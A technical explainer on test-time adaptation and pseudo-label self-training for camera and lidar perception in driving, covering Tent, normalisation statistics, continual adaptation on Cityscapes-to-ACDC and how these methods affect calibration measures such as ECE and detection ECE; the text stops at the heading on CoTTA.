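# Test-time adaptation and pseudo-label self-training in driving perception, and their effect on calibration

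## Adapting without labels, and what calibration measures

A perception model in a driving system turns camera images or lidar scans (distance measurements from laser pulses) into a description of the road. It may assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, or draw a box around each object. Engineers train it on hand-labelled data, and its error rate usually rises when it is used in a city, in a kind of weather or with a sensor that the training data lacked. Test-time adaptation and self-training adjust the model to such conditions without new labels by training it on its own predictions.

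A model attaches a confidence, which is a probability or score, to each prediction. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. Training a model on its own output can move accuracy and calibration in opposite directions, so a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the vehicle's other systems can still rely on the confidence.

### A daylight model in fog and at night

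*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) presents a large synthetic driving dataset, built in a simulator, and reports how a camera model trained only on clear daylight performs in other conditions. The model, a semantic segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel, scored 83.6% mean intersection over union (mIoU) in clear daylight, 62.4% in fog, 54.6% in rain and 42.8% at night. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over all classes.

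In the same study, an object detector's mean average precision fell from 46.9% to 21.0% in fog and 15.4% at night. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of returned boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), and benchmarks usually average it over classes. The scenes were simulated, but performance declined in a similar pattern on BDD100K, a dataset of real driving video.

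Labelled fog and night images would allow ordinary retraining, but they are expensive to produce. Sun and colleagues point out that this is why real driving datasets often have labels only on selected frames. Weather can also change within a single drive, long before anyone could label the new images. Unlabelled images of the new conditions cost almost nothing because the camera is already recording them.

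Fog mostly causes what *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) calls covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same. Moving to a city with many more cyclists also causes label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. According to the survey, most test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift, though a real deployment can easily involve both.

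### Which data the model sees, and when

The source model is the model trained on labelled data, before any adaptation. Target data are the unlabelled data from the new conditions. Methods differ in how much target data they need at once and how long an update lasts.

In offline self-training, engineers store a whole target set, say a month of foggy drives. The source model labels it, the engineers train a new model on those labels, and they usually repeat the cycle for several rounds. They can test the result on a small labelled sample before putting it into vehicles. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count adaptation to a stored target set as one branch of test-time adaptation. Xiao and Snoek use the term only for updates made alongside prediction, which is clearer.

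In online test-time adaptation, the deployed model receives a stream of small image batches. It updates itself on each batch, predicts it and moves on without revisiting it. The updates persist, so whatever the model learned from the first foggy minute carries over to the second. Episodic adaptation makes the same sort of update but restores the source model after every batch or even every image. A bad update then damages only the batch that caused it, but the model can't accumulate what it learns about fog.

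In continual test-time adaptation, the model keeps adapting as conditions change, such as from clear to fog to night and back, without resetting to the source model. Liang and colleagues name two dangers specific to long runs: error accumulation, where errors grow because later updates learn from earlier mistakes, and forgetting, where the model gets worse on the original conditions.

Published experiments do not always fit a single setting. Sun and colleagues adapted their model frame by frame through sequences that drifted from day to night and back, but started afresh for each sequence, so the protocol was continual within a drive and episodic between drives. This beat the offline alternatives they tried when few sequences were available, but an offline method that adapted in small steps from day towards night did better when there were many. When the sequences returned to daylight, the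 adapted model did not regain its original daylight accuracy.

Unlabelled adaptation can also reduce accuracy from the start. In the same study, an offline method that kept using labelled source data raised mIoU in rain from 54.6% to 61.0%, and to 64.9% when it adapted through intermediate degrees of rain. In fog, it lowered mIoU from 62.4% to 59.1%, and the gradual version lowered it further, to 57.3%, even though both versions had foggy images to learn from. Without target labels, the training itself would not have revealed the drop.

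### Softmax, entropy, pseudo-labels and batch normalisation

A classification network ends in one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. A segmentation network predicts a class and a confidence for every pixel. A detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a score.

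Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = − Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For example, three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. The predicted class stays the same, so confidence rises but accuracy does not change. Entropy minimisation, which updates a model to make its probabilities more concentrated, can therefore lower its loss without correcting any predictions.

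A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were a true label. In the simplest form, the training loss for an unlabelled image x with predicted class ŷ is

loss = − w(x) · log p_ŷ(x)

where w(x) is a weight. Setting w(x) to 1 above a confidence threshold and to 0 below it keeps only the predictions that look reliable. Minimising the loss raises the probability of ŷ whether or not ŷ is right. Liang and colleagues treat some wrong pseudo-labels as unavoidable under a shift and describe three responses: clean the labels, filter them through the weight, or choose a loss that tolerates mistakes. Filtering by confidence works only as well as confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, so the quality of the confidence already matters inside the adaptation, before any other part of the vehicle uses it.

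Many adaptation methods act on batch normalisation, a layer type that keeps the internal signals of a network (its activations) in a steady range. For an activation x it computes

output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that activation, called the layer's statistics. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The affine parameters γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. In normal deployment, μ, σ², γ and β stay fixed. Fog reduces contrast, so a layer that still subtracts the daylight mean and divides by the daylight standard deviation can pass on values outside the range that later layers learned to handle.

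Recomputing μ and σ² from the foggy batch corrects part of this without a loss or pseudo-labels. Changing γ and β requires a loss, and Tent, which later work often builds on, uses the entropy of the predictions. The recomputed statistics are poor estimates when the batch is small, and Liang and colleagues single out a batch of one as the hardest case. A vehicle that must make predictions for each frame as it arrives is close to that case.

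### What ECE measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct, for every p. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the usual estimate sorts the n predictions into M confidence intervals, or bins, and compares averages within each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

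ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) the share of them that is correct and conf(B_m) their mean confidence.

Suppose the daylight model makes 1,000 predictions in fog. For 600 of them, the mean confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.80, a gap of 0.15. For the other 400, the mean confidence is 0.60 and the accuracy is 0.55, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the predictions: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

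The absolute value in the ECE formula hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This model is overconfident in both bins. A model with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.95 in the first bin, and confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.60 in the second, would be underconfident in both but would also have an ECE of 0.11. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists a signed version without the absolute value, which gives −0.11 for the overconfident model and +0.11 for the underconfident one. In the signed version, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, so the two measures should be reported together.

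ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters when reading driving results. Sun and colleagues report an ECE for softmax confidence, before any adaptation, of 3.3% in clear daylight, 48.8% in fog and 64.7% at night. A gap of 64.7 points could come from a model that is nearly certain but right about a third of the time, or from one that is mostly right but rarely confident. Both have the same ECE, but the first is far more dangerous on a road. On real BDD100K images, ECE was about the same in fog (9.7%) as in clear daylight (9.6%), but rose to 48.6% at night.

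Accuracy and ECE also don't always improve together. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. They also found that a large network's test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its probabilities on test images got worse. Lane notes that a classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If 60% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class with a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but ignores the input.

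The fog example has an overall accuracy of 0.70 and a mean confidence of 0.81. If adaptation raised the accuracy to 0.74 and the mean confidence to 0.95, a table of accuracies would show a gain of four points. But the ECE would be at least 0.21, nearly double what it was, because it can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

Measuring ECE reliably takes a lot of labelled data. Lane reports that for a model whose true calibration stays fixed, the measured ECE falls as the test set grows, so values from a short foggy sequence and a long daylight one are not directly comparable. Even two versions of ECE designed to reduce this bias need at least 500 predictions to detect an error of 10% reliably, and 10,000 for an error of 2%. In online adaptation, the model also changes with every batch, so an ECE over the whole run pools predictions from many successive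 models and can be low even when the final model is poorly calibrated.

### Pixels and boxes

Segmentation studies usually apply the same formula, treating each pixel as a prediction. *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) describes the ideal as 90% of pixels with 90% confidence being correct. Pixels are plentiful, since one image from the SHIFT cameras has about a million. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses a random subset and finds that the estimate is stable above 10,000 pixels per image, with almost identical results from three calibration measures. This shows that the estimate changes little with the choice of pixels. However, neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so a million pixels from one foggy street provide much less evidence about calibration than a million independent predictions.

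Class size is the larger problem. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, and pedestrians fill very little of it. If 99% of the pixels have a gap of 0.01 and the remaining 1%, all pedestrian, have a gap of 0.40, then with the two groups in separate bins the ECE is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 0.014. The model looks excellent even though its confidence on pedestrians is off by 40 points. *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation* (2023) warns that ECE also tends to overstate performance on underrepresented classes in lidar data, where the network labels individual points.

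*On the calibration of underrepresented classes in LiDAR-based semantic segmentation* (2022) argues that computing ECE separately for each class and averaging the results does not solve the imbalance. The pedestrian term, for instance, includes every pixel, and for the vast majority the pedestrian probability is correctly close to zero. In the example above, this would shrink the 40-point gap to about 0.004 in the pedestrian term. It is more useful to restrict the calculation to pixels that the model labels as pedestrian, or to those that really are pedestrian.

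The segmentation models in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), tested on street scenes among other data, looked well calibrated at pixel level and seemed to need no correction. This is limited reassurance, because easy, plentiful pixels can produce that result by themselves. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) finds, across four models, that mispredicted pixels contribute more to miscalibration than correct ones. Fog and darkness produce more mispredicted pixels.

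Detection needs a different definition of calibration error, because accuracy includes correct negatives, and the places a detector correctly leaves empty can't be counted. Detection ECE (D-ECE) replaces accuracy with precision, computed over the boxes the detector returns. A box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with a real object exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. *Cal-DETR* (2023) notes that recall also involves objects with no detection, which have no confidence score to compare.

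Suppose 100 pedestrians are standing in fog and a detector returns 40 boxes, each with a score of 0.9, of which 36 are correct. Precision is 0.9, so the D-ECE is zero, even though the detector missed 64 people. Conde and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, object that D-ECE ignores missed objects, an omission they consider potentially critical for safety. Their alternative, which Lane describes, counts each missed object as a false box with confidence 1. The same detector then scores 64/104, or about 0.62. Using confidence 1 is a convention, and the resulting number combines missed objects with wrong confidence scores. Reporting recall beside D-ECE measures the two separately.

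Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) take that second approach in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, their survey of detection across changing conditions. They define the task as reducing detection loss on target data under separate constraints, which include keeping recall of candidate regions close to its source level and calibration error below a limit. If no candidate region covers a pedestrian, the detector will miss that pedestrian however well it scores the other regions. An adapted detector could even improve its D-ECE by no longer returning boxes for difficult objects.

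D-ECE also depends on the minimum score for including a box. Detectors often return hundreds of boxes with scores near zero, and Lane notes that these can dominate the measure. Adding 900 well-calibrated boxes at a score of 0.02 to 100 boxes with a gap of 0.30 lowers the D-ECE from 0.30 to 0.03. The minimum score therefore has to be the same before and after adaptation. D-ECE also treats a box that barely passes the overlap threshold the same as one that fits the object exactly. Localisation-aware ECE instead compares confidence with precision multiplied by mean overlap, so boxes with confidence 0.9, precision 0.9 and mean overlap 0.6 have a gap of 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36. It still leaves out missed objects.

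### How the rest of the vehicle uses confidence

Guo and colleagues illustrate the need for calibration with a self-driving car. If its obstacle detector cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. In this kind of sensor fusion, an overconfident sensor can distort the combined estimate. Suppose a camera and a lidar independently assess whether a pedestrian is at a given spot, and the prior probability is 0.50. The lidar gives a probability of 0.20. If a calibrated camera gives 0.80, the combined probability is 0.50. If the camera is overconfident and gives 0.95, the combined probability rises to 0.83. If the camera were instead overconfident that the road was empty, the combined probability would be too low, making the car less likely to brake.

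Tracking links boxes from successive frames into the path of one object. Trackers commonly start a new track only from a box above some score, so an overconfident detection of a reflection on a wet road can create a phantom vehicle, and a cyclist whose score is too low can go untracked for several frames. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path, and may weigh possible obstacles by their probability or ignore those below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a drop in score from 0.52 to 0.48 removes an object from consideration, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 may change nothing. The harm from a given ECE therefore depends on where in the score range the errors fall and on the thresholds downstream. Adaptation changes the model, so thresholds that engineers set for the source model's scores may no longer be suitable.

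## Entropy minimisation and normalisation updates

Tent adapts a deployed model by minimising the entropy of its predictions on incoming images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) chose entropy as the training signal after finding that low-entropy predictions were wrong less often and that heavier corruption raised entropy on CIFAR-100-C, a copy of the CIFAR-100 test images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Tent needs no source data and can adapt a model trained in the ordinary way.

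### One update, step by step

Before the first batch, Tent freezes every weight except the scale γ and shift β of the batch-normalisation layers. It also discards the means and variances that those layers stored during training. A foggy batch of 64 images then goes through these steps:

1. The first normalisation layer computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each channel (the map of responses to one learned feature) over all 64 images, and normalises the channel with them.
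2. The layer applies its current γ and β and passes the result on. Each later normalisation layer computes its own μ and σ² from signals that the earlier layers have already corrected, until the network reaches the logits.
3. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These are the predictions that the rest of the vehicle receives.
4. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch.
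5. A backward pass finds the gradient of that average with respect to every γ and β, and the optimiser moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The predictions for a batch therefore depend on its own statistics, but only on the entropy steps from earlier batches. When a car enters a tunnel, μ and σ² change immediately, while γ and β still have the values learned outside. Predicting the batch again after the update would remove this delay but require a second forward pass. In their offline experiments, Wang and colleagues update the model on the target data before making predictions.

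The scales and shifts that Tent updates make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Updating all the weights never improved on the source model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then made the model worse. Updating only the scales and shifts still takes memory, because the backward pass needs the stored activations of the whole network. Han, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, measured peak memory of 1,546 MB for Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, against 453 MB for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone.

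### The gradient of the entropy

Step 5 starts from the derivative of the entropy H = − Σ_j p_j log p_j with respect to each logit. Raising logit k raises p_k and lowers the other probabilities:

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j (1[j = k] − p_k)

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j equals k and 0 otherwise. The derivative of p_j log p_j with respect to p_j is log p_j + 1, so the chain rule gives

∂H/∂z_k = − Σ_j (log p_j + 1) p_j (1[j = k] − p_k)

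= − p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

The remaining sum equals 1 − H, because the probabilities sum to 1. The ones cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = − p_k (log p_k + H)

Suppose a model assigns a pixel in fog probabilities of 0.6 for pole, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.1 for vegetation. The entropy is about 0.898, and its gradients with respect to the three logits are about −0.232, +0.092 and +0.141. Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so it raises the logit for pole and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 on the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 and lower the entropy to about 0.81.

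This update improves the prediction if the pixel shows a pole, but makes the model more confident in a mistake if it shows a pedestrian. The entropy falls by the same amount in either case. With supervised cross-entropy training, the gradient depends on the true label: it is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for the others. If the pixel shows a pedestrian, the gradient is 0.6 for pole, −0.7 for pedestrian and 0.1 for the remaining class, so descent would raise pedestrian and lower pole.

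Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove the general result that an entropy-descent step on the logits raises the leading class more than any less probable class. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for either class gives the same entropy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) therefore concludes that entropy alone cannot distinguish between two equally confident models that assign opposite labels to some of the images.

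The gradient vanishes at both ends of the confidence range. When all classes are equally likely, log p_k equals −H and every term is zero. When one class has nearly all the probability, its log p_k and H approach zero, and so do the probabilities of the other classes. With two classes, the size of the gradient is p(1 − p) · |log(p/(1 − p))|. It peaks at about 0.22 when the confidence is near 0.82 and is only about 0.007 at a confidence of 0.999. Predictions that are fairly confident but not certain therefore influence the update most.

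Tent can correct mistakes only because all predictions share the same γ and β. If it could move each logit separately, it would never change a predicted class. Wang and colleagues note that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class, and they rely on the batch to prevent it. When the model favours the right class at most pixels in a foggy scene, a change in γ and β that sharpens those predictions can also raise pedestrian above pole at a pixel the model had misclassified. If the model favours the wrong class at most pixels, the shared update can spread the error.

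### The original results, and how much comes from the statistics

Steps 1 to 3 alone constitute a method known as batch-normalisation adaptation. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two papers from 2020. Nado and colleagues replaced the source statistics with those of the test batch, while Schneider and colleagues mixed the two according to the batch size.

Wang and colleagues used this method as a baseline, so the two effects can be separated. Their CIFAR tests used a 26-layer network, batches of 128 images in shuffled order, and 15 types of corruption at the highest of five severities. In the digit test, they adapted a model trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits (MNIST). In the segmentation test, they adapted a model trained on frames from the video game GTA to Cityscapes, a set of real urban driving images. All the results below come from offline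 adaptation, and the Tent digit result is after a single pass.

| Test | Measure | Source model | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | error, % | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | error, % | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | error, % | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| GTA to Cityscapes | intersection over union, % | 28.8 | 31.4 | 35.8 |

On ImageNet-C, a larger corruption benchmark with 1,000 classes, Tent ran online and reached an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalisation statistics alone. The best earlier method in the comparison that used no outside images trained the network on adversarial noise and had an average error of 50.2%.

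New normalisation statistics account for 89% of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C but only 37% on the driving images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a result similar to the CIFAR one, with new statistics raising accuracy by 36.65 points under one corruption and Tent raising it by 39.88. The share also varies within a benchmark, as *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) shows for ImageNet-C at the highest severity. For Gaussian noise, the error fell from 97.8% to 84.5% with new statistics and to 71.6% with Tent, so new statistics contributed about half of the gain. For reduced contrast, it fell from 94.6% to 75.9% with new statistics and only slightly further, to 74.9%, with Tent.

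Tent re-estimates the normalisation statistics for each batch, but its entropy updates to γ and β carry over to later batches. In the same ImageNet-C comparison, ordinary Tent had an error of 42.5% in fog, compared with 51.5% for new statistics alone. An episodic version, reset after each batch, had an error of 53.2%. A single entropy step therefore did not help there, and the benefit came from accumulating many small steps. This accumulation also means that a bad entropy step can affect later batches, whereas a bad estimate of the statistics affects only its own batch.

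Wang and colleagues also compared the adapted networks' internal features on noisy images. Updating the normalisation statistics moved the features closer to those for clean images. Tent moved them away from the clean-image features and towards those of a network adapted with the true labels. So normalisation undoes part of the corruption, while the entropy loss changes the features to suit the classification task.

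The segmentation result is the paper's only test on driving images. Adapting to one image at a time, with ten steps per image and a reset before the next, did slightly better, at 36.4%. The adapted model improves on the source model but is still weak. A different network trained on labelled Cityscapes images scores 76% in experiments by Lim and colleagues.

Tent also had clear failures from the start. It raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, which is harder than the reverse. It also did not help on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The source models made more errors on these sets than on the original ones. This matters for driving because a new city may differ from the old one in subtler ways than added blur or noise.

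### Batches, class proportions and a driving stream

Tent works best when batches are large and mixed, class proportions stay stable, and most of the model's predictions are correct. Published experiments have tested each condition, but mainly on photographs of single objects.

To measure the effect of batch size on CIFAR-10-C, Lim and colleagues compared batches of 200 images down to a single image, with a source model whose error was 18.3%:

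| Images per batch | New statistics only, error % | Tent, error % |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Both methods become worse than no adaptation somewhere between 16 and 4 images per batch. Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error. With one image per batch, normalisation gives each channel the same mean and variance in every image, which removes differences between images that the classifier needs. The entropy loss can't repair this, and with two images per batch Tent is no better than new statistics alone.

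In the 2026 CIFAR-10-C study, however, Tent's accuracy peaked at 128 images per batch and fell slightly at 512 for 7 of 12 combinations of corruption and severity. A likely reason is that larger batches leave fewer gradient steps for the same number of images. When only the normalisation statistics were updated, accuracy kept rising with batch size in all 12 combinations.

Tent's failure with single images is clearest on ImageNet-C. Under severe Gaussian noise, a 50-layer network had 2.2% accuracy before adaptation. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* reports that Tent, updating on one image at a time, lowered this to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. With a sliding window of recent images, Tent reached 28.1% using 32 images and 29.5% using 64, about the same as with ordinary batches.

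*Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes a sliding window that stores the last b images. The system passes all of them through the network to make a prediction for the newest one. It updates the weights only every b images, because consecutive windows overlap almost completely, and it uses a smaller learning rate. The vehicle gets a prediction for every frame without waiting for a batch to fill, but each prediction requires processing b images.

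A window provides more images but doesn't guarantee that they vary. The ImageNet-C window held photographs of many different objects. A camera recording ten frames a second fills a 64-image window in 6.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 90 metres. All 64 frames show the same street in the same light, with many of the same vehicles. Their mean and variance reflect that street as much as the fog, so normalising with them can remove information about the scene's contents.

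Lim and colleagues filled each batch with CIFAR-10-C images sorted by class. Recomputing only the normalisation statistics then gave an error of 77.6%, even with 200 images per batch, compared with 14.5% when the images were shuffled. Most of the sorted batches contained a single class, so subtracting the batch mean removed much of the information that identified that class. This is a harsher test than most driving, because a street scene always contains several classes, but a tunnel or an empty motorway is closer to the sorted test than to a shuffled benchmark.

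Minimising entropy can also push predictions on such batches toward a single class. Kang and Guo prove that if every prediction in a batch has the same leading class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the mean entropy. Once L falls to 0.1, that average is at least 90%. Tent's loss has no term to counteract this, and the updates to the shared γ and β keep the model biased toward that class on the next street.

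Segmentation softens the batch-size problem, since a single image supplies statistics from a great many positions. That helps explain how Tent could adapt to one Cityscapes image at a time. Real shifts between driving datasets give a less favourable picture. Lim and colleagues trained a segmentation model on Cityscapes and adapted it in batches of two images:

| Target data | Source model, mIoU % | New statistics only | Tent |
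|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (real) | 43.5 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| Mapillary (real) | 54.4 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| GTA (video game) | 43.7 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| SYNTHIA (synthetic) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Cityscapes (no shift) | 76.2 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Tent improved the model only on SYNTHIA, where the source model was weakest. It made the model worse on Cityscapes itself, where nothing had changed, because it replaced good normalisation statistics with noisy ones. The benefit of adapting can outweigh this harm when the shift is large, but it did not for the smaller shifts between real datasets. These results are the most direct evidence here about ordinary driving, and they suggest that the GTA-to-Cityscapes gain should not be taken as typical.

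Tent can help even when the model is mostly wrong. It failed on house numbers, where the source model was wrong 71% of the time, but helped under Gaussian noise, where updated normalisation statistics still left an error of 84.5%. Undecided predictions have small gradients, so the model can still learn something useful if the predictions that clearly favour one class are usually right. Without labels, a vehicle cannot directly check this. The share of these predictions that are right can also change during a run, which is one reason Tent may help at first and fail later.

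### Later changes to the statistics and the loss

Several later methods repair the statistics and keep Tent's loss. *TTN* mixes the mean μ of the current batch with the stored source mean μ_s:

mean used = α μ + (1 − α) μ_s

with a matching formula for the variance. The weight α differs by channel, and engineers learn it on labelled source images, which they alter to imitate a shift, before deployment. The learned weights rely more on the current batch in early layers, which respond to appearance, and more on the source data in deep layers, which respond to content. In the segmentation test above, this raised mIoU from 43.5% to 47.4% on BDD100K and from 54.4% to 56.9% on Mapillary. Adding Tent's entropy step brought the scores to 47.9% and 57.8%. On these real driving images, then, careful statistics supplied most of the improvement, and the entropy loss became useful only on top of them.

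Other methods avoid batch statistics or change which parameters they adapt. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) finds that networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute statistics within each image, cope better with small batches. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) adds small layers to the network and adapts those instead of the batch-normalisation layers. With two images per batch on CIFAR-10-C, this lowered Tent's error from 82.6% to 37.1% for one network. With 16 images, the error fell only from 23.1% to 20.3%. Updating more parameters can also help when the shift is large. In a test that moved from rendered objects to real ones, Wang and colleagues lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6% with Tent, and to 39.6% by updating every layer except the classifier.

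Changes to the loss mostly address one of two weaknesses. The vanishing gradient means that confident predictions, which are usually the most reliable, contribute little. Thopalli, Turaga and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore adopt a likelihood-ratio loss from Mummadi and colleagues:

loss = − log( p_ŷ / (1 − p_ŷ) )

where ŷ is the leading class. Its gradient for the leading logit is −1 at every level of confidence. For the pixel with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three gradients are −1, +0.75 and +0.25. *SPARNet* (2025) pursues the same goal by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the entropy, which makes confident predictions look less certain and so gives them a larger loss. Both changes also strengthen the pull of confident mistakes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) accordingly warns that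 such losses are only as good as the confidence they use.

The other weakness is that Tent's loss is lowest when the model gives every image the same class with certainty. A common remedy subtracts the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over the B predictions in a batch:

loss = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄)

The first term still makes each prediction confident, while the second favours predictions spread across many classes in the batch. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) combines a term like the second with a filter that drops the least confident images. This term pushes the batch's average prediction towards equal shares for all classes, which suits a balanced benchmark but not a street where road covers far more pixels than pedestrians. Kang and Guo instead estimate the class shares from the first batches, using the order in which the model ranks the classes, then hold the estimate fixed.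 They tested this on image classification with models trained on image-text pairs. In a car, a fixed estimate made on a motorway would be out of date in a town centre.

Filters such as those in EATA and SAR keep Tent's loss but skip predictions that seem unreliable. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with terms that keep the network's internal features varied. *ZeroSiam* (2025) adds a small predictor and blocks the gradient along one branch of the network, so that the model can't lower its loss simply by collapsing (no longer predicting some classes that are still present).

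In 2025 and 2026, researchers use Tent mainly as a baseline, though newer methods still include its loss. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, calls entropy minimisation the dominant choice for a wide range of methods. Tent's accuracy is still competitive under favourable conditions. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Han and colleagues measured accuracies of 37.4% for Tent and 37.1% for their own method, which compares target images with a small store of source images. Tent's ECE was higher, however. On Cityscapes-to-ACDC, a camera benchmark that cycles through bad weather and night, Tent's segmentation score declines as adaptation continues.

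A reported improvement over Tent is hard to interpret without the batch size and the order of the images. At two images per batch, a method can beat Tent by a wide margin just by avoiding poorly estimated normalisation statistics, even if its loss function is no better than Tent's.

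## Continual adaptation of camera segmentation through changing weather

A car may drive through fog, darkness, rain and snow within one winter, so its segmentation model has to keep adapting without getting worse. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) built a test for this from real street images and proposed CoTTA, a teacher-student method that researchers still use as a baseline. Nearly all the driving results below measure segmentation accuracy (mIoU), so they don't show whether the adapted models' confidence stayed reliable.

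### Ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow

The Cityscapes-to-ACDC test starts from SegFormer-B5, a transformer network for segmentation trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset, provides 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, with the same classes as Cityscapes. The model sees the four conditions in that order, segmenting one image at a time and updating itself after each. Labels are used only to score the predictions. The full sequence of 1,600 images runs ten times, and the model never resets to its source weights.

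Tent and recomputed normalisation statistics gave these scores (mIoU, %):

| Condition | Source model | New statistics only | Tent, round 1 | Tent, round 4 | Tent, round 7 | Tent, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| Night | 40.3 | 38.0 | 40.2 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 29.8 |
| Rain | 59.7 | 54.6 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Snow | 57.8 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 47.8 |

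In the first round, Tent improved on the source model only in rain, by 0.4 points. Its scores then fell in every condition, and by the tenth round they were down by about a quarter at night and about a tenth in fog. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* and got nearly the same decline, to 62.5% in fog and 30.4% at night.

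Over all ten rounds, Tent averaged 52.3% in the original experiment and 52.7% in the repeat, compared with 56.7% for the unadapted source model. These averages understate the damage because they include the early rounds. In the tenth round, the original Tent run averaged 47.8%, almost nine points below the source model.

Updating only the normalisation statistics averaged 52.0%, with the same score in every round because nothing carries over from one image to the next. SegFormer has only one batch-normalisation layer, and its other normalisation layers already compute their statistics within each image, so this method had little to correct. Estimating that one layer's statistics from a single image lowered the score. Tent's first-round scores show no such loss, so its later decline comes from the accumulated entropy-minimisation steps.

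Segmentation may be especially prone to such a decline. In *Test-Time Training for Semantic Segmentation with Output Contrastive Loss*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point to its severe class imbalance, which biases a model towards common classes such as road and makes it overlook rare ones such as pedestrians.

### How CoTTA labels an image and learns from it

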